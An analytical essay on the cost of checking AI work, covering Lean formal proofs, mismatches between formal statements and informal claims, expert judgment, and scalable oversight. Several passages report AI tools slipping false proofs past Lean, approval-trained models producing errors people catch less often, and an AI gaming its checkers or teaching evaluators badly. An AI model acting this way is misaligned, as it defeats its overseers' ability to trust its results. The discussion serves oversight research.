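Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A proof in Lean reduces to a long series of small steps, each applying an axiom, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules.

Suppose Lean already has the theorem that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and someone wants to prove that 6 is even. They apply the theorem to 4, which requires a proof that 4 is even. Lean's kernel checks that the proof they supplied is for that statement and that 4 + 2 equals 6. It then checks the proof that 4 is even in the same way, down to the axioms. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks, so it doesn't matter whether the author is more capable than the evaluator. If an author skips a step by typing "sorry", Lean reports that the proof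 is incomplete.

Writing proofs in this much detail used to be very slow. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

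At the Kepler project's rate of 25,000 lines per work-year, the AI's 13-million-line Fermat proof would take 520 work-years. That figure overstates the AI's output because its proofs tend to be padded. When an AI wrote 500,000 lines on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, pruning cut them to 200,000. A proportional cut to the Fermat proof would lower the estimate to about 208 work-years.

Formalizing a proof can now also take less time than finding it. OpenAI's agents needed about 88 hours to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

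Checking a proof by machine can require powerful hardware. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts on his Xena blog that his own computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to run the Fermat proof. It worked on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Companies can buy that computing power, and the check needs hardly any expert attention. Reading the same proof would be infeasible. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) describes recent AI-written proofs as too large for any one person to read, understand and check.

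### The question the kernel can't answer

Maher Kallel, a consultant, and Mohamed El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, give the strongest argument that this cost has moved instead of vanishing. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), they separate three questions that people run together when they say that someone has verified a proof:

- Does each step follow from the ones before it?
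- Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal question?
- Is the result new and important?

The kernel answers only the question about steps. Kallel and El Louadi expect its cost to fall to zero, while the cost of checking one statement's meaning stays roughly constant. They also think that no machine can do the check on meaning, even in principle. The argument comes from the philosopher James Fetzer, who used it in 1988 about computer programs and the physical machines that run them. Applied to mathematics, it goes like this:

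1. A mathematician has an informal question Q and a formal statement S, and wants a machine to confirm that S means Q.
2. A formal check can only compare formal objects, so the machine needs a formal version of Q. Call it S′.
3. Someone now has to confirm that S′ means Q, which is the same problem as before.
4. The process therefore goes on forever unless a person simply judges that some formal statement means what mathematicians are asking.

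The argument is right about formal checks, since no derivation in Lean can establish what an English sentence means. But it doesn't follow that a person has to make the judgment. A language model can read the English question and the Lean statement and compare them directly, as a person does. Its answer would be fallible, but the regress rules out only certainty about meaning, which human readers never had either.

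Researchers can measure how well AI makes this judgment. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 197 formal statements from 18 real Lean projects, each paired with the informal mathematics it was meant to express. In 110 cases, the two didn't match. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of six AI models, gave the right answer 82.7% of the time. That figure and the model's other reported score imply that it caught 92 mismatches, missed 18, and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 faithful statements.

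Suppose 100 statements in a batch of 1,000 are unfaithful and the model performs equally well on them. It would flag about 250 statements, including 84 of the unfaithful ones, and miss the other 16. A person who read only the flagged statements would do a quarter of the reading and reduce the share of unfaithful statements from 10% to 1.6%, which still falls short of a 1% standard.

The real saving may be smaller. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, first assigned the correct answers, and a person decided only the cases where it was unsure, so errors that AI models share would not count as errors. Other evidence is less encouraging. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) reports that AI reviewers disagreed with one another and that an AI review accepted a faulty first definition of the Moore–Penrose inverse, a standard mathematical object. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author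 compared seven successful AI formalizations with their sources and found three that didn't match. One had a "sorry" inside its central definition.

Some Lean projects already combine the two kinds of judge. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Palomar, a registry that opened in August 2026. Palomar checks each proof mechanically and adds an AI review of whether the formal statement faithfully expresses the informal one, but warns that this does not replace expert review. Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI agents, treats the agents' definitions as untrusted until they have passed adversarial review and later results have built on them.

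### How much is left to read

Another reply to the regress argument is that a statement is far shorter than its proof, so even if a person must read the statement, that may not take long. The best data for this reply come from Kallel and El Louadi themselves. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with formal proofs of all ten. The proofs total 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. One of the most technical statements is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

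The Lean statements in OpenAI's files introduce 218 definitions of their own. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors, so a reader can usually trust that its version of a term is the standard one. OpenAI's local definitions each have to be checked against the literature. The statements about spherical codes come with 60 definitions for four theorems, and those about a problem in cryptography come with 40, including a new definition of the class NP. If comparing one definition with its standard meaning takes half an hour (an invented figure), checking all 218 takes 109 hours, or about 11 hours per result.

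That takes real work, but the amount doesn't grow with the length or difficulty of the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line of Lean, though its proof takes 13 million lines. By contrast, Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, which nobody has proved, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Even a perfect policy couldn't shorten that statement without better libraries.

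Once experts have checked a definition and added it to Mathlib, people also don't have to check it again for each new theorem that uses it. Kallel and El Louadi recommend that AI companies use library definitions wherever they exist. In mathematics that people already know how to state, the human part of checking should therefore take less work over time, even as proofs get longer. But if an AI worked with concepts nobody had defined before, its evaluators would have to understand the new definitions before they could tell what its theorems meant.

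### Which mistakes get through

A mistake in a formal statement sometimes comes to light because the statement can't be proved. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it will pass the kernel.

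The same thing protects more complicated results. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the exceptional groups on the list, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the statement is right. An error in the definition of one exceptional group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false.

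Machine checking does not catch a statement that is too weak, because a weak theorem is easier to prove than the intended one. Kallel and El Louadi take an example from the Kepler project. The intended result was that the density of any packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, with the same constant c for every packing. The version they describe allows a different c for each packing. The kernel's check would not reveal this difference, even in a project that Kallel and El Louadi describe as unusually careful.

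Lean's conventions can also make a statement easier to prove than it looks. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, so a claim about ratios may hold in cases where the informal version makes no sense. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* lists such "junk values" among the problems that passed the proof checker and were later found by people or by tests people had designed.

An evaluator can therefore concentrate on whether the statement claims too little. This is much less work than reading the proof, but it needs someone who knows what the theorem should say. Kallel and El Louadi add that people used to do this check without noticing. A referee who read a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and would probably see if the theorem was about the wrong ones. Lean replaces the line-by-line reading, so this incidental check no longer happens. OpenAI's records list the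 ten August results as "agent-reviewed", meaning an AI reviewed the statements.

### One company, two results

Kallel and El Louadi illustrate the danger by comparing two OpenAI results from 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians expected a rescaled grid to be essentially the best arrangement, but the model found much better ones. The same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin published a shorter version of the argument, which they had checked themselves, and explained where its ideas came from.

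One of the August results was about group theory. The rotations of a cube form a group, because doing two in a row has the same effect as a single rotation. Mathematicians can build an algebra, called a von Neumann algebra, from any group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. In the early 1980s, Alain Connes conjectured that a group's algebra identifies it uniquely if the group meets two conditions: each element other than the identity belongs to an infinite family of related elements, and the group has a rigidity called property (T). OpenAI's model found infinitely many different groups that meet both conditions and share one algebra.

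A critique appeared within a day, claiming that the groups failed the condition about infinite families. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it publicly, and others found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. Readers then noticed that the institution of the critique's author seemed to exist only as a website and that the text looked machine-written. The dispute was still unresolved after four weeks, when Kallel and El Louadi were writing. As far as they could tell, no specialist had read the 223-line statement and reported publicly on what it meant. They blame the shortage of people who both know this field and read Lean.

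The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases differ in more ways than how people checked them. Anyone can understand what it means for two points to be one unit apart, while the Connes statement needs 22 definitions. The unit distance result also attracted five mathematicians right away. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that two cases from one company are a narrow basis.

The objection was also easier to settle than they suggest. They agree that the formal statement includes the condition about infinite families and defines it in the standard way. They think the dispute was about whether the proof had established the condition for the right groups, which a reader couldn't determine from the statement alone. But the theorem only requires that such groups exist, so if the code had built different groups from the paper's, the kernel would still have confirmed that those groups satisfied the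 condition, and the conjecture would still be false. Someone who trusted the kernel needed to check only the definitions. The more serious question was about property (T), which OpenAI's file defines using a restricted range of mathematical objects. Kallel and El Louadi say an expert should examine this, but they don't call it an error.

The dispute ended in OpenAI's favor. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) also disproves the conjecture, using a different pair of groups. Zhou worked with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, independently of OpenAI. The two constructions use the same general mechanism. In OpenAI's basic pair, the groups differ in one component, so only one group has elements that return to the start after exactly four repetitions. Zhou keeps the components the same and changes how one acts on another.

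Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten August results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem. They note that Zhou's pair shows the conjecture is false but does not reproduce OpenAI's infinite family. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, now records the infinite family as a result. Even so, on September 13 the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing the critique's abstract, which says that the conjecture "remains open".

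Checking objections also takes work. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an early audit that reported an error in one of the other August proofs. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original page.

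### When the code and the paper differ

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard found that the code doesn't always cover the paper. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the papers before some formalizations were finished.

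OpenAI's papers on four-dimensional spheres, dated December 4, 2026, also claim more than their Lean code proves. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture says, roughly, that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. One exception disproves it, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many exceptions. Readers can rely on Lean's kernel to know that the conjecture is false, but they have to examine the claim about the infinite family more closely.

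Even when the theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper, the proofs may differ. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to turn a proof about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 into Lean. The written proof wrongly factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was still true, and ChatGPT produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean code passed might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

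Bastounis and colleagues found milder differences between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching Lean estimate requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the code doesn't verify the written proof.

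This difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know that solutions can blow up, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate elsewhere can't rely on Lean for it. Once Bastounis and colleagues knew where to look, they asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to compare that lemma with the code, and it found the discrepancy in three minutes and 24 seconds.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because prose can be ambiguous. No method can therefore work on every text, but the result doesn't establish how hard any particular text is to translate. An author can avoid the difficulty by writing the formal statement first and letting the machine find any proof of it.

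### Proofs that nobody reads

Objections to machine-checked proofs are older than Lean. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using its proof. They said long mechanical proofs of programs never go through this process because nobody wants to read them. After the October release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) repeated the argument about AI in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They object that people must still check the definitions, that the checking software may be wrong, and that an unreadable proof is of no use.

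To show that definitions are difficult, they cite Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. A cube fits, with 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Euler hadn't thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians took about a century to find a good definition. Machine checking can help people get such definitions right. If a definition admits the hollow cube, the formula is false, and no proof of it could pass Lean's kernel.

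Their complaint about the checking software is stronger. In the summer of 2026, AI tools found ways to get false proofs past Lean, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to DeMillo and Lipton, at least one independent checker missed such errors too, because it had the same blind spots. A false theorem in a shared library would be especially harmful, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

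They go too far, though, in saying that a reader must also trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the kernel checks the finished proof however the AI found it. People can also share the work of making the kernel trustworthy. Once programmers fix a bug and rerun the old proofs, every user benefits. Finding each bug takes a lot of work, but that work doesn't have to be repeated for every theorem. The danger is an AI with an incentive to look for new bugs, and running several independently written checkers is a partial defense.

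DeMillo and Lipton also point out that OpenAI withdrew and revised several of the October papers because of errors, which they take as evidence that automated proof is unreliable. Buzzard reports that the three papers OpenAI had retracted by mid-November, because of a sign error, had no Lean code. On his account, those retractions are better evidence for machine checking than against it.

Their remaining complaint, about usefulness, is that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and teaches nobody any mathematics. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a related point in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that people have verified in Lean, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself. If the aim is human understanding,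 checking takes almost as much work as before. For training an AI, though, one reliable bit is most of what a reward requires, and researchers can also use it as an answer key for testing human judges.

### When tests are the specification

Software developers have relied on machine checking for decades, mostly through tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Together, the tests serve as a specification, but a much looser one than a theorem in Lean, because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

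In March 2026 METR reported that the people who maintain software projects would have refused to merge about half of the AI-written code changes that passed automated tests. A maintainer may refuse a change because it breaks something that no test covers, or because it works but is hard to read and doesn't fit the rest of the project. Both count as flaws that the tests missed, because an informed user rejects the output.

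If half of the changes that pass the tests are flawed and the acceptable missed-flaw rate is 1%, the formula V = κ · ln(q/ε) gives 3.9κ of checking per change, compared with 2.3κ in the earlier example, where 10% of outputs were flawed. Passing tests is therefore a poor reason to skip review. The estimate that half are flawed predates the strongest current models, which may do better, though training on tests alone doesn't reward a model for writing code that maintainers like.

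Formal methods replace the tests with a proof that the program meets its specification for every possible input. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains why AI suits this work. The laborious part is finding the proof and its supporting facts, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats. An AI can guess these repeatedly because a checker rejects the wrong guesses. But the checker can't detect a mistake in the specification.

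A specification for a sorting program might say only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI could prove that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. One easy way to find such an omission is to give the specification random inputs paired with deliberately wrong outputs and check whether it rejects them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends this kind of testing, called fuzzing, alongside careful review.

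With both conditions in place, the specification for sorting never has to grow. It fits a beginner's program and the fastest one an AI could devise, so a wider capability gap adds nothing for people to check. Few products have such a fixed specification. A specification for hospital records software has to cover who may see which record, what happens when two nurses edit the same chart, and which rules apply in an emergency. Each feature adds conditions, and some of them conflict. An AI that can build a system eight times as large gives people at least eight times as many conditions to get right, unless the new features reuse old rules, as new theorems reuse the definitions in Mathlib.

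## How long it takes to become able to judge

When OpenAI published its disproof of Connes's conjecture, few people knew both the mathematics and Lean well enough to read the formal statement. Those who did had spent years learning. The formula V = κ · ln(q/ε) doesn't include those years, because it covers only the work of an evaluator who is already qualified.

### Spreading the cost of training

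Suppose an evaluator trains for three years, or about 6,000 working hours, and then spends 2.3 hours checking each output. The average time per judgment, including training, depends on how many judgments the evaluator makes.

| Judgments made after training | Training per judgment | Training plus checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 hours | 602 hours |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 100,000 | 3.6 minutes | 2.4 hours |

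One evaluator can't complete the 100,000 checks in the bottom row at 2.3 hours each, because they would take 115 years of full-time work. At five minutes each they would take just over four years, so only quick judgments let an evaluator's training be spread over that many checks.

For someone who checks full time, each hour of checking requires T/L hours of training, where T is the length of the training and L is how long it stays useful. Three years of training that stays useful for a 30-year career adds six minutes to each hour, so a 2.3-hour check takes 2.5 hours once training is included. If changes in the field make the training useless after three years, the total is 4.6 hours. If that happens after one year, the total is 9.2 hours, and evaluators spend three-quarters of their working lives in training. The search time κ is the same in every case.

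Checking could therefore become more expensive even if flaws never got harder to find. An AI that kept inventing new methods could both lengthen T and shorten L. But training rarely becomes outdated all at once, and updating old knowledge usually takes less time than starting again. Much of what people ask AI to do will also stay in fields that change slowly.

### Skills that nobody can write down

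Training takes years partly because experts can't put everything they know into writing. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how. He also says that what medical students learn about symptoms from textbooks is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

Polanyi also describes an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon began to expect the shock when those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong ones when the psychologists asked which syllables came before a shock.

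In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how scientists pass on this kind of knowledge. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser. The following year Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The scientists learned through visits, phone calls and colleagues who moved between laboratories, and often had to ask for more help when a first attempt failed.

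The laboratories with working lasers couldn't have written complete instructions, because they didn't know which details mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations couldn't make the parts. Yet another British group's laser worked with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group's worked with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

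Some of the missing knowledge wasn't tacit, since competing laboratories also kept details to themselves. Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or have not, put into words, formulae or diagrams. An AI could presumably write down much of what people haven't. The laser study is also about making something, and the result was easy to judge because a laser either works or doesn't. Tacit knowledge adds the most work to checking when there is no such test and an expert has to judge instead.

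An evaluator who senses a flaw but can't name it can still help train an AI, because choosing the better of two answers doesn't require a reason. But the evaluator can't turn the feeling into a rubric or specification, or tell a debate judge which claim is false. Christiano argues that flaws are easy to confirm once someone points them out, but nobody can point this one out. Other people have to trust the evaluator or spend years acquiring the same sense.

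The evaluator's hunches may still be good, and researchers can measure how good by using outputs whose flaws they already know. Suppose 10 outputs in 100 are flawed, and the evaluator has a bad feeling about 18, including nine of the flawed ones. Rejecting all 18 leaves one flawed output among the remaining 82 (1.2%), but also rejects nine good ones. The test requires knowing which outputs are flawed, and that knowledge is scarcest in the fields that rely most on hunches.

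### A novice choosing between two experts

Someone who can't judge a piece of work can try to judge its author instead. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, describes the novice's options as assessing the issue directly or assessing the experts' reliability. Goldman chooses to assess the experts' reliability, since a novice who could settle the issue wouldn't need experts.

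Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, interests that might bias them, and their track records. When both experts are AI systems stronger than every human, track records are the most reliable of the five.

Goldman thinks a novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or support the conclusion. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is a fallible sign that the first has more expertise. Answering quickly and smoothly is a weaker sign, because a witness can be coached to do it.

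The fluency of an AI's answer is almost no evidence that the answer is correct. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers on each of two topics and told it to treat them as authoritative. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic. One question was whether optimal ways of packing objects explain the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. As far as physicists know, they don't. Two physicists scored ordinary ChatGPT's answer 7 and 8 out of 10. The altered version explained fluently that they do, and both physicists gave it zero. Collins and colleagues expected non-specialists to find such answers convincing but didn't test this.

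Debate relies on the idea that unanswered objections remain useful if both AIs are about equally capable. If one is much stronger, it may win even when it is wrong.

Goldman's analysis of agreement is particularly relevant to AI. Suppose expert A says that a claim is true, and then expert B agrees. B's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(B agrees, if the claim is true and A endorses it) / P(B agrees, if the claim is false and A endorses it).

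If an AI endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its endorsement raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 80%. Endorsement by a second, equally reliable AI that makes its mistakes independently raises it to 94%. If the second AI instead agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, its endorsement raises the probability only to 86%. Any number of copies that always agree with the first AI would leave the probability at 80%.

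Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that agreement between experts who aren't independent can sometimes count as evidence. For AI systems, researchers can partly avoid this dispute by measuring how often two models make the same mistake on questions with known answers. But they can't be sure that the models' errors overlap as much on harder questions.

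Credentials don't help much, because they come from people who have mastered the field. Nobody can certify an AI's mastery of a subject it knows better than any person, and if another AI certifies it, someone has to vouch for that AI.

A novice can often easily get evidence about experts' interests. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. Such evidence helps a novice choose only when one expert has less reason to mislead than the other. If the experts are two AIs that developers trained to win evaluators' approval, the novice has reason to be careful with both and no reason to prefer either.

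A track record avoids most of these problems because a claim that only experts can assess now may be obvious to everyone later. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130. Few people today can work out whether it is right, but anyone there that day will know. People who know nothing about engines can also see that a car runs again after a mechanic fixes it. The size of the capability gap doesn't matter because the novice only has to see the result.

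But track records are slow to build. Showing that an AI errs no more than 1% of the time takes about 300 outputs with known outcomes. If the outcomes take seven years to appear, as with start-up investments, developers will have replaced the model long before then. Goldman suggests that proven experts can lend credibility to the people they train, but a new model may not be reliable in the same ways as the one it replaces. A good record on claims that people can eventually check is also weaker evidence about claims they can never check.

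### Learning to judge through conversation

Novices might escape this problem if learning to judge work were much faster than learning to do it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that a person can come to understand a field by talking with its practitioners, without ever practicing it, which they call interactional expertise. Their boldest conjecture is that such a person could in principle be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They admit that the conjecture may be wrong, but when they tested blind people in conversation, hoping to find where it failed, they were surprised to find no limit.

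According to Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, peer review already relies on this kind of expertise. Reviewers often assess work they couldn't have done themselves.

Collins tested the idea on himself after about a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. He couldn't do their calculations or build their equipment. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the test. He and a physicist answered the same seven technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell them apart. Seven of the nine couldn't, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

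In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, he repeated the test with eight new questions. Several groups answered them, and several marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from Collins | Marks from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
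| Three physicists from nearby fields | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |

Collins's marks separated specialists from everyone else, much as the physicists' did, whereas the two social scientists gave everyone nearly the same mark. This is good evidence that he had learned to judge answers without learning to do physics. But he had spent about ten years at it, so the result doesn't show that judging is quick to learn. The answers were also explanations in words, so the test couldn't show whether he would notice a mistake inside a long calculation.

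Collins's mistakes show how judgment goes out of date when a field changes. On a question about why physicists might build a detector underground, he thought the specialists had given the wrong answer, but their understanding had advanced over the previous decade and his hadn't. He says he could have caught up on the technical points in a short conversation. He found it harder to recover his sense of whose opinions to take seriously, which takes years of acquaintance.

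Collins and Evans also think that this expertise decays without regular contact with practitioners. If AI systems did work that no human could do, they would be its only practitioners. Evaluators would then have to talk to the AI to learn how to judge it, and an AI that had learned to win approval, deliberately or not, could teach them badly.

Some checks may require almost as much skill as doing the work. In university mathematics, according to Osano's *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a student can check an integral by differentiating the answer, but deciding whether a model of an epidemic makes sensible assumptions takes much of the skill needed to build one. Osano recommends that students do the work themselves before they delegate it. In his account, calculators did little harm because students had already learned the basics and calculators could do only arithmetic, whereas generative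 AI is not limited in this way. He leaves open whether people need to do mathematics before they can judge it, or whether this only reflects how universities have taught it. The answer would greatly affect how much training judges need.

### Where the next judges come from

If people do need practice, automation could remove the work that provides it. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "Missing Junior Loop" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They write the yearly change in a person's experience S as

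δ · T_e^γ · (T_m + σ · T_sim)^(1−γ) − d · S.

T_e is time spent studying, T_m is time spent on routine work, and T_sim is time spent on simulated practice. The number σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, is how much an hour of simulation counts relative to an hour of real work. γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, is how much theory matters, δ (delta) is the speed of learning, and d is the rate at which experience fades.

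Because the formula multiplies study by practice, study can't make up for having no practice. If γ is 0.5 and automation cuts a junior's routine work from 1,600 hours a year to 100, new learning falls to a quarter of what it was, and the junior would have to study 16 times as much to restore it. Adding 1,000 hours of simulation, each worth half an hour of real work, brings learning back to about 61% of its original level.

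Catalini, Hui and Wu expect senior experts to lose their advantage too, because the experts' corrections become training data for the AI that replaces them. A model trained on thousands of an expert's decisions might also pick up tacit knowledge, such as a sense of quality that no one has put into words. Its judgments might not be reliable on unfamiliar work, however.

Gan (2026) adds in *Execution and Evaluation* that a shortage of judges would take years to appear, because today's senior evaluators trained long before AI arrived. Suppose companies permanently halve their junior hiring, juniors take ten years to become senior, and 3.3% of seniors leave each year. The number of seniors stays the same for the first ten years, then falls to 86% of its original level by year 20 and 76% by year 30. The new seniors may also judge less well, since they had less practice. Gan calls this prediction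 untested, and companies began using these tools too recently for anyone to have tested it.

Employment data can at least show whether the first step, a loss of junior jobs, is happening. Gan reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. The fall was concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than assist with it. Hosseini and Lichtinger examined records of about 65 million US workers. At companies that advertised for people to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell about 9% relative to other companies within six quarters, mostly because they hired fewer juniors. The trend in senior employment did not change.

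AI may not be the main cause. Lambert and Schindler found that the occupations most exposed to AI are also the ones where people can most easily work from home. When they analyzed the effects of both on hiring together, the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared, while the effect of remote work remained. Gan's results are also mixed. Since 2012, office jobs that mostly involve producing work have grown more slowly than those that involve judging it, and this trend didn't shift after 2022. A separate test of young workers' employment found no effect, though it couldn't measure hiring. Companies may be training fewer juniors, but the data don't establish that AI is the reason, and they can't yet show a loss of people able to judge the work.

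Existing judges should face more work much sooner. In one of Gan's examples, machines check 20% of outputs and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% get checked. If AI doubles the number of outputs and nobody hires more checkers, the share falls to 40%. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, papers have received about four reviews each since 2021, but since 2022 the reviews have become shorter and reviewers have reported less confidence in them.

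Catalini, Hui and Wu think AI can help replace the lost practice by creating realistic exercises for each learner. For example, an AI could plant known flaws in reports or code and tell trainees which ones they missed. Trainees might then see more flaws in a month than they otherwise would in a year. This would shorten training considerably if σ is high, but nobody has established how high it is for skills such as judging research. Someone also has to understand a flaw well enough to plant it, so these exercises would prepare people best for mistakes that experts or AI systems can already recognize.

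## Whether AI assistance keeps checking affordable as the gap widens

Training more human judges takes years, but AI systems can already help existing judges by searching for flaws, which shortens the search time κ. A stronger policy may lengthen κ again by making subtler mistakes. If κ doubles each time the policy's time horizon doubles, AI help has to halve κ each time to keep checking time constant. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, halving κ only once would offset less than four months of progress.

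### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

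Also in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training language models on human approval can make their errors harder for people to catch. They asked people to judge the models' answers under a time limit. With the same amount of time, people accepted wrong answers from the trained models more often than from the untrained ones, by about 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 on programming problems. The training didn't make the models right more often.

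The models in these experiments were much weaker than today's, and none of the experiments measured how the value of AI help changes as the capability gap widens.

### Oversight as a game

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper, Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get something past it. They give both sides Elo ratings. If the opponent's rating is D points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

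1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

An overseer wins half the time against an equal opponent, 9% of the time when 400 points behind, and 1% when 800 points behind.

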